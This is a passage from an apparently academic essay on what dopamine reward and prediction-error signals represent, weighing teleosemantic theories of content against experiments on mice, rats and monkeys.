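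Schulte's preference for the immediate cause creates a problem for reward that doesn't arise for vision. In the toad's case, he considers only causes outside the animal. But some plausible contents of r, such as energy balance, are states of the animal's own body. If internal causes are allowed, the most immediate one will be the nerve signal just before r, which is the result the theory was meant to avoid.

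### Rewards that have not yet arrived

Dretske and Schulte both start from what causes a signal. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) compares two versions of teleosemantics that differ on whether a signal's content must be one of its causes. On Neander's causal version, a state represents C if it has the function of being produced in response to C. On the correlational version, a state represents C if it has the function of occurring when C does, whether or not C causes it. Collier's example is a barometer. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm, so the needle's position correlates with the coming storm even though the storm doesn't move it.

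The experimenter's program switches on the light and then opens the valve that delivers the juice. The burst comes at the light, about a second too early for the juice to have caused it. It therefore can't represent that juice is coming on the causal version, which requires a signal to be caused by what it represents. The correlational version requires only that juice is more probable given the burst, and that the burst has the function of correlating with juice. If the chance of juice in any given second is 0.05, and rises to 0.8 just after a burst, then the burst carries log₂(0.8 / 0.05) = 4 bits of information about juice that hasn't been delivered yet.

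A defender of the causal version could look to the past instead and say the burst represents that juice has usually followed this light. Earlier drinks did help cause the burst, by raising V(light) to 1. But that content would still be true after someone emptied the reservoir, so the signal would be correct even while the monkey waited at a dry tube. This reading would also make the discount factor hard to explain. An animal has reason to give less weight to juice it must wait for, but there is no obvious reason for a record of past deliveries to give less weight to the slower ones.

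Collier prefers the correlational version because it explains behaviour better. Someone who looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella does so because rain is coming, and the position of the needle doesn't by itself make the umbrella a sensible choice. But on this version, several links in the chain qualify as the content. Collier accepts this in the toad's case, where the shape of the prey explains how the visual system works, and its being prey explains why the toad snaps. Even more links qualify for δ, since a burst correlates with the light, the juice, the sugar and the energy, and all of these correlations helped the monkey's ancestors. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories relying on statistical dependence alone assign content to the wrong link. A theory therefore needs a further criterion for selecting among the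 correlations.

### Starting from the task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, chooses among candidate contents by the system's task. For Shea, a task is an outcome that the system reliably brings about in varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, the survival of the individual organism, or learning with feedback. A state then represents the condition whose correlation with that state directly explains success at the task, without relying on a further correlation.

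Suppose the monkey's task is to get juice by touching a lever when a light comes on. The burst correlates with an image on the retina, but this helps with the task only because the image correlates with the light. The correlation with the light helps only because the light correlates with juice. The correlation with juice helps directly, because getting juice is the task. So when the actor uses the burst to choose what to do, the burst's content concerns the coming juice, not the retinal image or the light.

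If the task is to keep the body supplied with energy, though, the correlation with juice is only another intermediate step. The test follows the chain to the outcome that defines the task, so the signal's content depends on how we define the task. Shea's three processes, learning, natural selection and survival, can define it differently. When a monkey learns to press a lever for calorie-free sweetener, feedback stabilises the habit, and the habit reliably produces a sweet mouthful. But natural selection and survival favoured the reward system because it kept monkeys fed. The burst before the sweetener is therefore true if learning sets the task and false if selection or survival does.

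When the signal is r, the task has to come from selection or survival rather than from learning, because r itself was the feedback that stabilised the lever-pressing. If r represented whatever outcome it had stabilised, anything that reliably produced r would count as a correct cause of it, and r could hardly ever be wrong.

Shea's requirement that the system bring about the outcome in varied circumstances helps keep the content from extending all the way to offspring, even though selection favoured feeding only because fed animals reproduced. If an experimenter moves the food, a monkey finds another way to it. The mechanisms that use r make no comparable adjustment when a meal fails to lead to offspring. An experiment can test whether they make one when a sweet taste fails to bring energy.

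### Where learning is heading

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a representation's content is the property it would probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning revised it. A three-year-old who sees her first tiger and calls it a big kitty already has a representation of house cats, because correction will lead her to stop applying it to tigers. A frog that would never learn to stop snapping at pellets has no representation with this kind of content.

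Buckner developed the theory for animals that learn to predict their sensory input, and thinks that simple conditioning produces more basic contents. But the value estimates of a reinforcement learner also fit his definition. Each error revises V(s), and over many trials these revisions move it towards W(s), the true expectation. So on his theory, V(s) represents W(s) even early in training, when the two are far apart.

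Although no error signal corrects δ itself, δ changes as V improves, and when every estimate is right it equals the real change in the animal's prospects. If we extend Buckner's theory to δ, it therefore favours a content about the world over one about the estimate. The theory then implies that the burst at the first juice in training is false, even though that burst corrects V in the right direction.

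The theory also looks circular, because content depends on the correction of errors and an error seems to be a failure to match content. Buckner replies that a system can detect its errors without anyone first deciding what its representations are about. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking, hears none, and revises. It compares current input with current expectation, at a lower level where natural selection or simpler learning has already fixed the contents. Since this comparison needs no information about where the animal's revisions will end, the theory doesn't require the future to affect the present.

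This reply works for V and δ. A learner can compute r + γV(s′) − V(s) and apply the update whatever the letters stand for, so we can describe what V is moving toward without mentioning the content of δ. Buckner says that there would be no prediction error if an animal's representations indicated their contents. But a perfect estimate of an uncertain reward removes only the *average* error, so the definition should refer to the average error instead.

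Avoiding the circle makes the theory depend on r. V moves towards the discounted sum of whatever r registers, so we need the content of r to know whether the estimate for a light that precedes sweetener concerns sweet mouthfuls or energy. Buckner sets aside supervised learning, in which an outside source gives the system the right answer, because the source then supplies what a theory of content should explain. Evolution played a similar role by determining what would count as r = 1, although a reward is not a right answer.

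The theory suggests looking at whether an animal comes to treat sweetener differently from sugar after living with the consequences of eating each. If it never does, there is little reason to say that any of its reward signals represent energy.

### Sugar without sweetness

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, separated sugar from its taste. They used mice without the gene trpm5, which taste cells need in order to pass on a signal of sweetness. The experimenters offered these sweet-blind mice and normal mice a choice between plain water and water with sucrose, which is ordinary table sugar. They then repeated the test with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, even the sweet-blind mice preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes. They never came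 to prefer the sucralose. Science News' *Calorie Kick* reports the same pattern in the dopamine measurements, with levels in the sweet-blind mice rising within an hour of eating sugar.

| Mice | Sugar | Sucralose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Preferred to water; dopamine rises | Preferred to water; dopamine rises |
| Sweet-blind | Preferred to water; dopamine rises | No preference; dopamine does not rise |

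Dopamine can therefore rise without a sweet taste, and it can also rise without calories. The brain seems to have at least two routes to reward, one from the tongue and one that depends on what happens after swallowing. If so, Neander's rule no longer excludes nourishment. The two routes also give Dretske's argument some support, because sugar normally activates both and neither route's own signal is present every time. But the list of routes is short and fixed, so learning can't rule out "tongue signal or gut signal" the way it rules out a list of lights and tones.

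*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* traces part of the second route. On alternate days, sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of a chamber and sucralose on the other. Two control groups later chose the sucrose side 70 ± 3% and 79 ± 5% of the time. Mice in which the experimenters had also destroyed a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and thirst, chose it 50 ± 7% of the time, as expected by chance. One of the two comparisons with the controls gave only p < 0.099, so the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. In earlier work by the same group, mice that could taste both drinks preferred sucralose to sucrose only if the experimenters paired the sucralose with direct activation of dopamine neurons, so mice with a working sense of taste can still distinguish a sweetener from sugar.

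This second route may not detect energy itself. *Dietary sugars*, a review, describes 24-hour tests in which sweet-blind mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, although the two sugars supply about the same number of calories. The sensors beyond the mouth may respond to glucose, or to something the body does with it, and glucose would then be a sign of energy, much as sweetness is. So finding a sensor further along the chain from sweetness to energy doesn't establish that the signal represents energy.

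The experiment has other limits. *Transient receptor potential (TRP) channels as drug targets* notes that animals can also taste glucose without trpm5, so the mice may still have tasted the sugar to some degree. Also, a rise in dopamine over most of an hour is very different from a burst that lasts a fraction of a second. The results show that the reward system responds to events after swallowing, but they don't establish the content of any particular burst.

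### Salt and the body's needs

With salt, experimenters can do the opposite, keeping the taste the same while changing the body's need for salt. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of dopamine and bodily needs, recommends sodium and water for this because an animal's appetite for either depends so directly on how much its body already has. Laboratory animals also get plenty of salt in their food, so a shortage is a new experience for them.

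Cone and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological State Gates Acquisition and Expression of Mesolimbic Reward Prediction Signals*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, while rats received a strong salt solution. Depleting the rats of sodium changed the dopamine response to the solution, whether or not they had experienced salt in that state before. In contrast, a response to a *cue* for salt developed only after the rats had extensive experience of salt while they found it rewarding, and from then on it occurred only when they needed sodium. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded dopamine neurons in the rat midbrain through optical fibres and likewise found that a lack of sodium changed the neurons' responses to tasting salt.

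In these experiments, the solution and its contact with the tongue are the same whether or not the rat needs sodium. If the size of r measured either of them, r would be wrong in at least one of the two conditions. The response also depends on the need, which is a reason to look further along the causal chain for what r represents. However, the response comes when the rat tastes the salt, before its body has absorbed much of it. A causal theory could therefore say that r represents salt in the mouth of an animal that lacks sodium, since the salt and the deficiency are both already present. On a correlational theory, r can represent the recovery that is about to follow. In that case r is a kind of forecast, although in the equation it stands for a reward that has already arrived.

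Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build need into the definition of reward. They describe the body by a set of quantities, such as its levels of sodium, water and glucose, each with a set point, the level that the body regulates towards. The animal's drive, D, is the distance between its present state and the set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

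r = D(before) − D(after)

A rat that is 5 units short of sodium and takes in 2 units moves from a distance of 5 to 3, so r = +2. If it starts at its set point, the same intake leaves it 2 units above, so r = −2. Several needs can share one scale. If an animal lacks 3 units of sugar and 4 of water, the straight-line distance is D = √(3² + 4²) = 5. Supplying all the sugar leaves a distance of 4, for a reward of 1, while supplying all the water leaves a distance of 3, for a reward of 2. This answers the objection that food and water have no common unit, without requiring a list of exchange rates.

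Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks reward, so defined, thereby keeps its body stable. Replacing each reward in the usual discounted sum by a fall in distance, and collecting terms, gives

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the animal's distance from its set points now, and D₁, D₂ and so on are its distances at later steps. Nothing the animal does can alter D₀. So as long as γ is below 1, making the left-hand side as large as possible is the same as keeping the later distances as small as possible, with the near future counting for more.

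According to the model, r is correct if the outcome moves the body towards its set points by the amount r represents. Most of that movement happens after tasting, so a brain that produces r at the first taste has to estimate the movement and can get it wrong. Examples include the monkey's sweetener and lithium chloride, which tastes much like table salt to a rat but supplies no sodium.

But a model's definition of reward isn't by itself evidence about what a brain signal represents. Someone who thinks r represents sweetness can accept that brains evolved to keep bodies near their set points, and say that they did so by responding to sweetness. The salt results count against this view more than the sugar results do, because they show that need changes the response to a fixed taste. The model also covers only rewards that restore some bodily quantity, which excludes a father's relief at his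 daughter's recovery, since that relief doesn't bring his sodium, water or glucose closer to its set point.

### Reward as evidence of something else

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes a more abstract link that could cover such cases. The proposal starts from two demands that pull apart. Whatever plays the role of reward in people has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, and it also has to be what people are ultimately trying to get. The nativist view meets the first demand, but it makes science and love worth pursuing only as a means to innate rewards, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the reward signal. The goal-based view has to explain how people acquire their goals. Learning is the natural explanation, but learning already requires something to aim at.

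De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are *evidence* about a hidden quantity called basic value, and that the mind tries to estimate and obtain basic value, not the signal. Basic value replaces r as the quantity that V adds up over future steps. The proposal is modeled on perception, where a pattern on the retina updates the brain's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, the sweetness of a doughnut raises the estimate of its value, and reading that it contains 600 calories can lower the estimate again. Pressing the button would only produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that the viewer recognizes as one.

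None of this requires a new learning rule. The usual update still leads V to the right answer if the signal is *unbiased*, meaning that after any given step it equals, on average, the basic value gained in that step. De Font-Reaulx describes a biased signal that follows sugar when basic value consists in healthy eating, so V does not converge on the truth. If a doughnut always produces a signal of 1 but has a basic value of −0.5, the estimate will rise to 1 and stay there. On Buckner's theory, that limit is a reason to say the estimate was about sugar all along, whereas on de Font-Reaulx's, the estimate is permanently mistaken about health.

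An animal whose only evidence is the signal could not tell whether basic value is health and the signal is biased towards sugar, or basic value is sugar and the signal is unbiased. Both hypotheses predict the same signals and the same errors at every step. Recordings of dopamine can't distinguish them either, since δ would be identical. A nativist can also explain the doughnut example, which is meant to show that people have other evidence. Reading "600 calories" may lead a person to expect discomfort or other people's disapproval, and so less innate reward later on.

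It is also unclear what basic value is. In an online discussion of a similar idea, Lorell asks what the "real values" that reward is evidence of would correspond to in the world, if anything. De Font-Reaulx answers the charge of believing in objective value by defining basic value through its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. If Kurt tries to maximise holiness, for example, we can explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy. On this view, whether anything makes estimates of basic value accurate is a separate question.

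That may be enough for psychology, but a theory of content can't leave the further question open. A signal is unbiased only if there is a fact about how much basic value each step brings. If nothing is holy, no signal can be good or bad evidence of how much holiness Kurt has gained. One could supply this fact by identifying basic value with movement towards bodily set points. That would give r a definite correctness condition, but it would again fail to cover the case of the father and his daughter. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that identifying an agent's values with expected value, or with the intrinsic reward of outcomes, gives an incomplete account of them. If that is right, we may not be able to identify what the father cares about with a hidden quantity behind reward, even if r is evidence of something.

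## Using dopamine recordings to separate reward, value and change in value

An experiment can bear on the content of δ if it changes one candidate and keeps the others fixed. Suppose a monkey twice receives 0.15 ml more juice than it expected, and the burst is twice as large on one occasion as on the other. Then the size of the burst can't depend on the extra volume alone. This is a finding about what the signal *tracks*, meaning what its size varies with when conditions that usually occur together are separated. To infer content from tracking, we also need a theory that connects the two and a reason to think the mechanism was working normally in the experiment. For example, vervets that give the eagle call at aeroplanes track eagles badly, but on Papineau's account the call still means "eagle".

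The theory of content determines which measurements matter. For Neander, content depends on what the producer responds to, so an experimenter should vary the properties of the drink or the cue and check whether the dopamine burst changes. For Millikan, content depends on what the consumers needed to succeed, so the experimenter should also alter the signal and watch what the animal does. Neither kind of experiment can separate two candidate contents that require the same signal in every case, such as a mismatch and a change in the system's own expectation.

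### Whether r measures an amount of juice

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, separated the volume of a drink from its worth to the animal. They first measured that worth, or utility, in two monkeys by having each choose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with equal chances of two amounts. On one day, a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml was worth the same to the monkey as a guaranteed 0.76 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. The experimenters then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued until they could draw a curve. In both monkeys the curve was steep in the middle and flatter at each end.

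They then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys saw cues for three gambles, without having to choose. The gambles were between 0.1 and 0.4 ml, 0.5 and 0.8 ml, and 0.9 and 1.2 ml. The better outcome was always exactly 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so the bursts it produced should have been equal across the three gambles if r measured volume. But the burst in the middle gamble, where the utility curve is steepest, was about twice as large as the others (effect sizes of 1.4, against 0.7 and 0.6). In 37 more neurons, responses to unpredicted drinks of up to 12 different sizes also followed the utility curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

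This is evidence against the view that δ measures extra volume. It is also evidence against extra sugar and extra calories, because 0.15 ml of the same juice contains the same amount of each in every gamble. The result is less decisive about r, which could still represent volume on a nonlinear scale, as decibels represent sound intensity. But a given difference on such a scale doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in volume, so δ would still need some other content.

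The evidence covers only rewards that were better than expected. When the monkeys got the smaller amount, the size of the dip in firing was not significantly related to the lost utility across either monkey's neurons, although it was in 14 individual neurons. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that firing may have too little room to fall, since it can rise about five times as far, or that losses may follow a different curve from gains.

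### Different rewards on one scale

Earlier recordings had shown similar bursts for apple and juice, but not that the brain puts the two on one scale. *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) tested this with cues for rewards that differed in flavour and in risk. Two monkeys chose between six such cues. In all 20 sets of three cues, a monkey that usually chose the first over the second and the second over the third also usually chose the first over the third. We would expect this consistency if the monkeys ranked all the cues on a single scale. The experimenters measured each cue's value on that scale by finding how much blackcurrant juice each monkey would accept in place of it.

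Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant to the other juice. One was indifferent to risk in these gambles, while the other liked it. The responses of 77 dopamine neurons showed the same pattern: flavour affected them in both monkeys, but risk affected them only in the monkey that liked it. In 20 further neurons, from one monkey, the experimenters compared juice with a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. The responses rose with the value the monkey's choices gave to each portion, whether it was food or drink, and 15 of the 20 neurons showed this individually. (A later analysis, *Reward Bases*, reports that some dopamine neurons respond differently to the two kinds of reward.)

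Preferences also change from moment to moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for juice, and the dopamine response reflected changes in subjective value from trial to trial. Many of these responses had two parts, an early excitation that probably reflected only stimulus detection and a later rise or fall that depended on value. Anyone who assigns content to "the burst" therefore has to specify whether that content belongs to the early part or the later one.

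### Subjective value and benefit

These results support the view that r is measured on a scale of subjective value. But the experimenters inferred subjective value from choices, and an animal can choose things that don't benefit it. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* starts from the idea that a reward's value depends on the benefits it provides for an agent, and then estimates value from what the agent chooses. If a monkey prefers sweetener to a nourishing paste, the reward it chooses is not the one that benefits it more.

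Dopamine may also agree with choice simply because it trains the choices. Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a temporal-difference model. The model learned to value a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml above one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, although both average 0.65 ml, and the monkeys had the same preference. If r were too high for some drink, a brain that learned this way would come to choose that drink too often, and r would still match the choices perfectly. So the match can't show that r is accurate, and to test that we need a measure of benefit that doesn't come from choices.

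Hunger provides one, at least roughly, because food does a full animal less good. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution before choosing between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward they had just consumed and, after a meal of food, rose for the sugar solution. The original pattern returned when the rats were hungry again. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food also produced less dopamine as soon as rats were full, before they could experience the cue together with the less attractive food. V can therefore change without the step-by-step learning in the basic model. In Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys, by contrast, the juice an animal had already drunk that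 day had no significant effect on its choices. Perhaps the amounts were too small to matter, in which case the monkeys' utility curve is a poor guide to how benefit changes as an animal fills up.

Gan, Walton and Phillips, in *Dissociable cost and benefit encoding of future rewards by mesolimbic dopamine*, found that dopamine release in rats reflected the expected benefit of a reward but not the effort needed to get it, unless that effort was unusually low. If δ represented how good an action is overall, it would be wrong whenever effort made a difference. The measurements fit better if δ represents the expected reward but not the effort. The rat must then take effort into account somewhere else before it decides.

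Dopamine recordings also make it hard to assign a fixed unit to δ. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, discusses a 2005 experiment in which each cue was followed by a particular amount of liquid half the time and by nothing otherwise. The amounts differed roughly tenfold, but the dopamine burst when the liquid came was essentially the same size for every cue. Gershman proposes that the neurons divide the error by a measure of how uncertain the coming reward is. If two rewards are worth 1 and 10, the errors when they arrive are 0.5 and 5, and a divisor ten times as large for the second reward makes the bursts equal.

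If that is right, we need to know the divisor before we can give a burst of a given size a correctness condition of the form "better by x". In Gershman's model the learning rate also rises with uncertainty, so the mechanism that receives the signal can partly restore the lost scale. The size of the error would then depend on both the burst and the learning rate. It isn't clear how general this rescaling is, because Stauffer and colleagues didn't find it across their three gambles, possibly because they used a larger range of rewards and varied them in a more demanding way.

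### Signals that climb towards a reward

Value, unlike δ, should stay high while an animal waits for a reward it expects, as in the example of the wine drinker looking for a corkscrew. Some dopamine signals stay high, and even climb, for several seconds. In one experiment, rats put their noses in a lit hole, waited for a sound, and then chose the left or right hole. Each side gave a sugar pellet with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and these probabilities occasionally changed without warning. Electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of six rats measured dopamine release every tenth of a second. Release rose at each event that brought the pellet nearer and fell once the rat had it. Within trials, release in all six rats correlated more closely with a model's V than with its δ.

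A comparison between successive trials supported the same conclusion. When a rat gets two rewards in a row, the second should surprise it less. If the level of dopamine tracks δ, the peak at the click that announces the pellet should be lower the second time. If it tracks V, the peak should stay the same and the level before the trial should rise, because the rat now expects more. The second pattern appeared when the rats had recently earned few rewards. The experimenters concluded that the level of dopamine represents value, and that the rest of the brain can use sudden changes in that level as prediction errors.

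They also altered the signal, which provides the kind of evidence Millikan's theory requires. When they used a laser to make dopamine cells fire just as a rat chose a side, the rat became more likely to choose that side again. When they instead made the cells fire as the light came on at the start of a trial, the rat began sooner. In trials where the rat wasn't already at the holes, the median delay fell from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. Dopamine therefore has at least two uses, one in learning and one in deciding whether to start work. The neuroscientist Berke proposes that the receiving cells switch abruptly between a learning mode and a performance mode. If they do, then on a consumer-based theory the same rise in dopamine could represent a change in value in the learning mode and value in the performance mode.

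A climbing signal is not yet evidence of value, however, because an error signal can climb too. *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting* shows how this happens if learned values decay. Suppose an animal walks down a corridor to a reward worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and that between one trial and the next it loses an amount equal to a tenth of each estimate. The estimates settle when each update puts back exactly what forgetting removes:

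0.5 × δ = 0.1 × V, so δ = 0.2 × V

The error never disappears, and it is proportional to value at every point. Over the last four positions before the reward, V is 0.35, 0.47, 0.63 and 0.83, while the error on leaving each position is 0.07, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17. Because both rise in the same proportion, researchers can't distinguish them using a recording of an ordinary trial.

In *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020) put mice in a virtual corridor, where they teleported the animals or changed the speed at which the scene moved past. In the example above, teleporting the mouse from the first of the four positions to the last makes V jump from 0.35 to 0.83 and stay there. The error is 0.9 × 0.83 − 0.35 = 0.40 at the jump, far above any error in the normal climb, and drops back to 0.17 one step later. If the scene instead speeds up so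 that the mouse covers two positions per step, the value of each position is unchanged, but the first error triples from 0.07 to 0.21.

The climbing signals behaved like prediction errors in these tests, and Kim and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons compute moment-to-moment changes in value in both brief bursts and slow climbs. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reaches the same conclusion using another navigation task, in which the climb developed with learning and was associated with better performance on the next trial.

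This is good evidence against value as the content of the climbing signal in those tasks. It doesn't fully explain the results in rats, whose dopamine level shifted between trials. Part of the difficulty is that dopamine release and cell firing can differ. Kim and colleagues say the value account includes the claim that climbing release arises independently of firing, and in some rat recordings release in the accumbens did follow expected reward while firing in the midbrain did not. Firing and release may therefore be two signals with different consumers, and "the dopamine signal" may not have a single content.

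The teleport test also does not distinguish between the other candidates for what the signal represents, because they all occur at the same moment. When the mouse jumps forward, its prospects improve, its estimate of them rises, and its earlier prediction fails to match what followed.

### Neurons that disagree about the same reward

All of this assumes a single δ with one zero point. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received drinks of varying size (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). For each neuron, they estimated the drink size at which its response changed from a dip to a burst, and found that this size differed between neurons. A medium-sized drink could make some cells fire more and others less at the same moment in the same animal.

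Unequal learning can produce such differences. Suppose juice worth 1 follows half the cues. A cell whose estimate rises and falls at the same rate settles at 0.5, the average. If a cell's estimate moves three times as fast after good surprises as after bad ones, it stops drifting only when

3 × (1 − V) = V

and so V = 0.75. With the rates the other way round, V = 0.25. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, give the general result: a learner with different rates for positive and negative errors arrives not at the average reward but at a quantity called an expectile, which lies above the average if good surprises count for more and below it if bad ones do. A collection of cells with different rates therefore stores information about the whole range of possible rewards. In Dabney and colleagues' data, the neurons that responded relatively strongly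 to good surprises also tended to have higher zero points, as this explanation predicts.

If the animal then gets a drink worth 0.5, the three cells' errors are −0.25, 0 and +0.25. If every cell represented how the animal's prospects had changed, at least two would be wrong, and would stay wrong however much the animal learned. All three are right if each represents how the payoff compares with that cell's own estimate. This is a better argument that the signal represents a mismatch, or at least that its content involves the system's estimates, than the single-cell recordings provide, because the disagreement among these cells is permanent and useful.

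Someone who holds that the signal represents something about the world can reply in two ways. Each cell could represent how the payoff compares with a different fact about the cue, such as a particular expectile of the rewards that follow it. These facts are as objective as the average, although it is harder to see what use an animal would have for any one of them alone. Or the cells could have content only as a group. Whether that is plausible depends on how dopamine reaches the regions that use it. If each target region receives dopamine from its own set of cells, the separate errors can have separate effects. If the dopamine mixes before it reaches those regions, they receive roughly the average of the three errors, which is 0 for this drink.

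Dopamine neurons vary more than this. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, cells that project to different regions have different activity patterns, many of which do not resemble reward prediction errors. The review also describes the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Both can be true if researchers specify which cells their claims about content concern.

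### Defining reward by the signal

The studies of utility measured subjective value first and then compared it with dopamine. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, reverse the order. They assume nothing about what reward is, and ask what pattern of responses *any* prediction error would have to show. Their setting is a lottery that can give several prizes, with a measured response each time someone receives a prize from it. They state three axioms:

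- If one prize produces a larger response than another when both could have come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that could give either.
- If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries could give.
- Every fully expected prize produces the same response.

The first axiom lets us rank prizes by how rewarding they are, and the second lets us rank lotteries by how much reward they lead someone to expect. The third fixes a common zero. With two prizes, a signal satisfies all three axioms exactly when we can assign numbers to the prizes and lotteries so that the response rises with the reward received and falls with the reward expected. The expected reward doesn't have to be an average, so each of the three cells with different estimates would satisfy the axioms.

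In 2010, Rutledge and colleagues applied the axioms to brain scans of people who won or lost $5 in lotteries with different odds. Activity in the striatum and several other areas satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, did not, and may instead reflect how noticeable an outcome is. The negative result is stronger because it rules out every prediction error model of that activity, however reward is defined. The positive result comes from scans, so it isn't direct evidence about dopamine.

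In this approach, "reward" is whatever quantity makes the signal behave like an error. We can therefore use the axioms to test whether a signal has the structure of an error, but we learn very little about its content. If an engineer connected a program's reward input to a thermometer, the program's error signal would still satisfy all three axioms, with temperature as the "reward". The axioms also determine only the order of the rewards. If assigning three prizes rewards of 1, 2 and 3 fits the responses, so does assigning them 1, 2 and 30, as long as we adjust the rest of the model to match.

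The definition doesn't settle what δ represents, and it doesn't assume an answer unless someone reads the ordinary meaning of "reward" into it. We need evidence from outside the signal, such as the choices that Lak and colleagues measured, to show that the quantity is reward rather than temperature, and we need more than choices to show that it is nourishment or benefit.

The bursts that stayed the same across a tenfold range of rewards raise a problem for the approach itself. Suppose one cue is followed by a small drink or nothing, and another by a large drink or nothing, and that the bursts to the two drinks are equal, as are the dips when nothing comes. Equal dips would mean that the two cues produce the same expectation, and equal bursts would then mean that the two drinks are equally rewarding. But they can't be equally rewarding if the large drink produces a bigger burst when either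 drink could follow the same cue. A signal that rescales in this way can still be an error in a looser sense, but it can't be explained by assigning each drink a fixed amount of reward.

### Looking back for causes

Some neuroscientists deny that the signal is a prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn by looking back from important events to what came before them. Suppose a light comes on in one minute out of ten, sugar arrives in one minute out of twenty, and sugar never arrives without the light. The light precedes sugar 100% of the time but occurs in only 10% of minutes overall. The difference, 0.9, suggests that the light is a cause of sugar or a sign of one. From the same figures the animal can work out how often sugar follows the light:

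1 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

The animal can therefore learn to predict sugar without using a prediction error. On this account, dopamine marks an event as meaningful, so that its causes are worth learning. A dopamine burst at the sugar would be correct if the sugar's causes are worth learning, however well the animal had predicted the sugar.

In one of their tests, mice received sugar at random times, and the dopamine burst grew with experience. On the standard account, the burst should be large from the start, since nothing predicts the sugar, and might shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. A defender of prediction errors could reply that an inexperienced mouse has to learn what the sugar does for it, so r grows over the first trials. This is possible if r depends partly on what happens after swallowing, but it is an extra assumption.

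Later experiments support different models. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with an odour that predicted reward, then added extra rewards at other times. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the dopamine response to the odour fell. When a second odour preceded them, the response fell much less, even though the first odour preceded a smaller share of all rewards in both cases. A prediction error can explain the difference. Uncued rewards could come at any moment, which raises the value of the time before the first odour and so reduces the increase in value when that odour appears. Cued rewards raise the earlier value less, because they can't come until the second odour has appeared. But Garr and colleagues (2024) weakened the link between one particular cue and its reward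 in rats, and found that a model based on causes fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

The climbing signals are also in dispute. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* trained mice to run down a virtual hallway for sugar and varied the gap between trials. Dopamine climbed on the way to the reward only when the gaps were short, although the mice ran about equally fast before the reward in both conditions. The corridor example above can't explain this, because neither V nor δ in it depends on how long the animal waited before the trial began. A more elaborate model might, for instance one in which the animal forgets less or discounts differently when rewards are rare.

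Prediction error models are flexible in this way because V depends on which state the animal takes itself to be in. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes mice that received a reward after 90% of cues, at varying delays. Their dopamine neurons responded most to the latest rewards. This makes sense if the mice had begun to conclude that they were in a trial without a reward. If they had instead expected the reward more and more as time passed, late rewards should have surprised them least. Such explanations are reasonable, but a theorist who is free to choose the states after seeing the data can make δ fit many recordings, so any one fit gives the model less support.

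If the causal account is right, these neurons don't correct a stored prediction, so Shea's argument doesn't apply to them. But it would still be unclear whether a mouse finds the event meaningful for the sugar's sweetness or its energy, because every drop provides both.

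## Testing whether dopamine signals also say which outcome occurred

As the wine and beer example showed, a single δ can't represent which drink has arrived. But a brain has thousands of dopamine neurons, which together could carry more than one number. To test whether they do, experimenters have to change which reward an animal receives while keeping the reward's value to the animal the same.

### Changing the flavour and keeping the value

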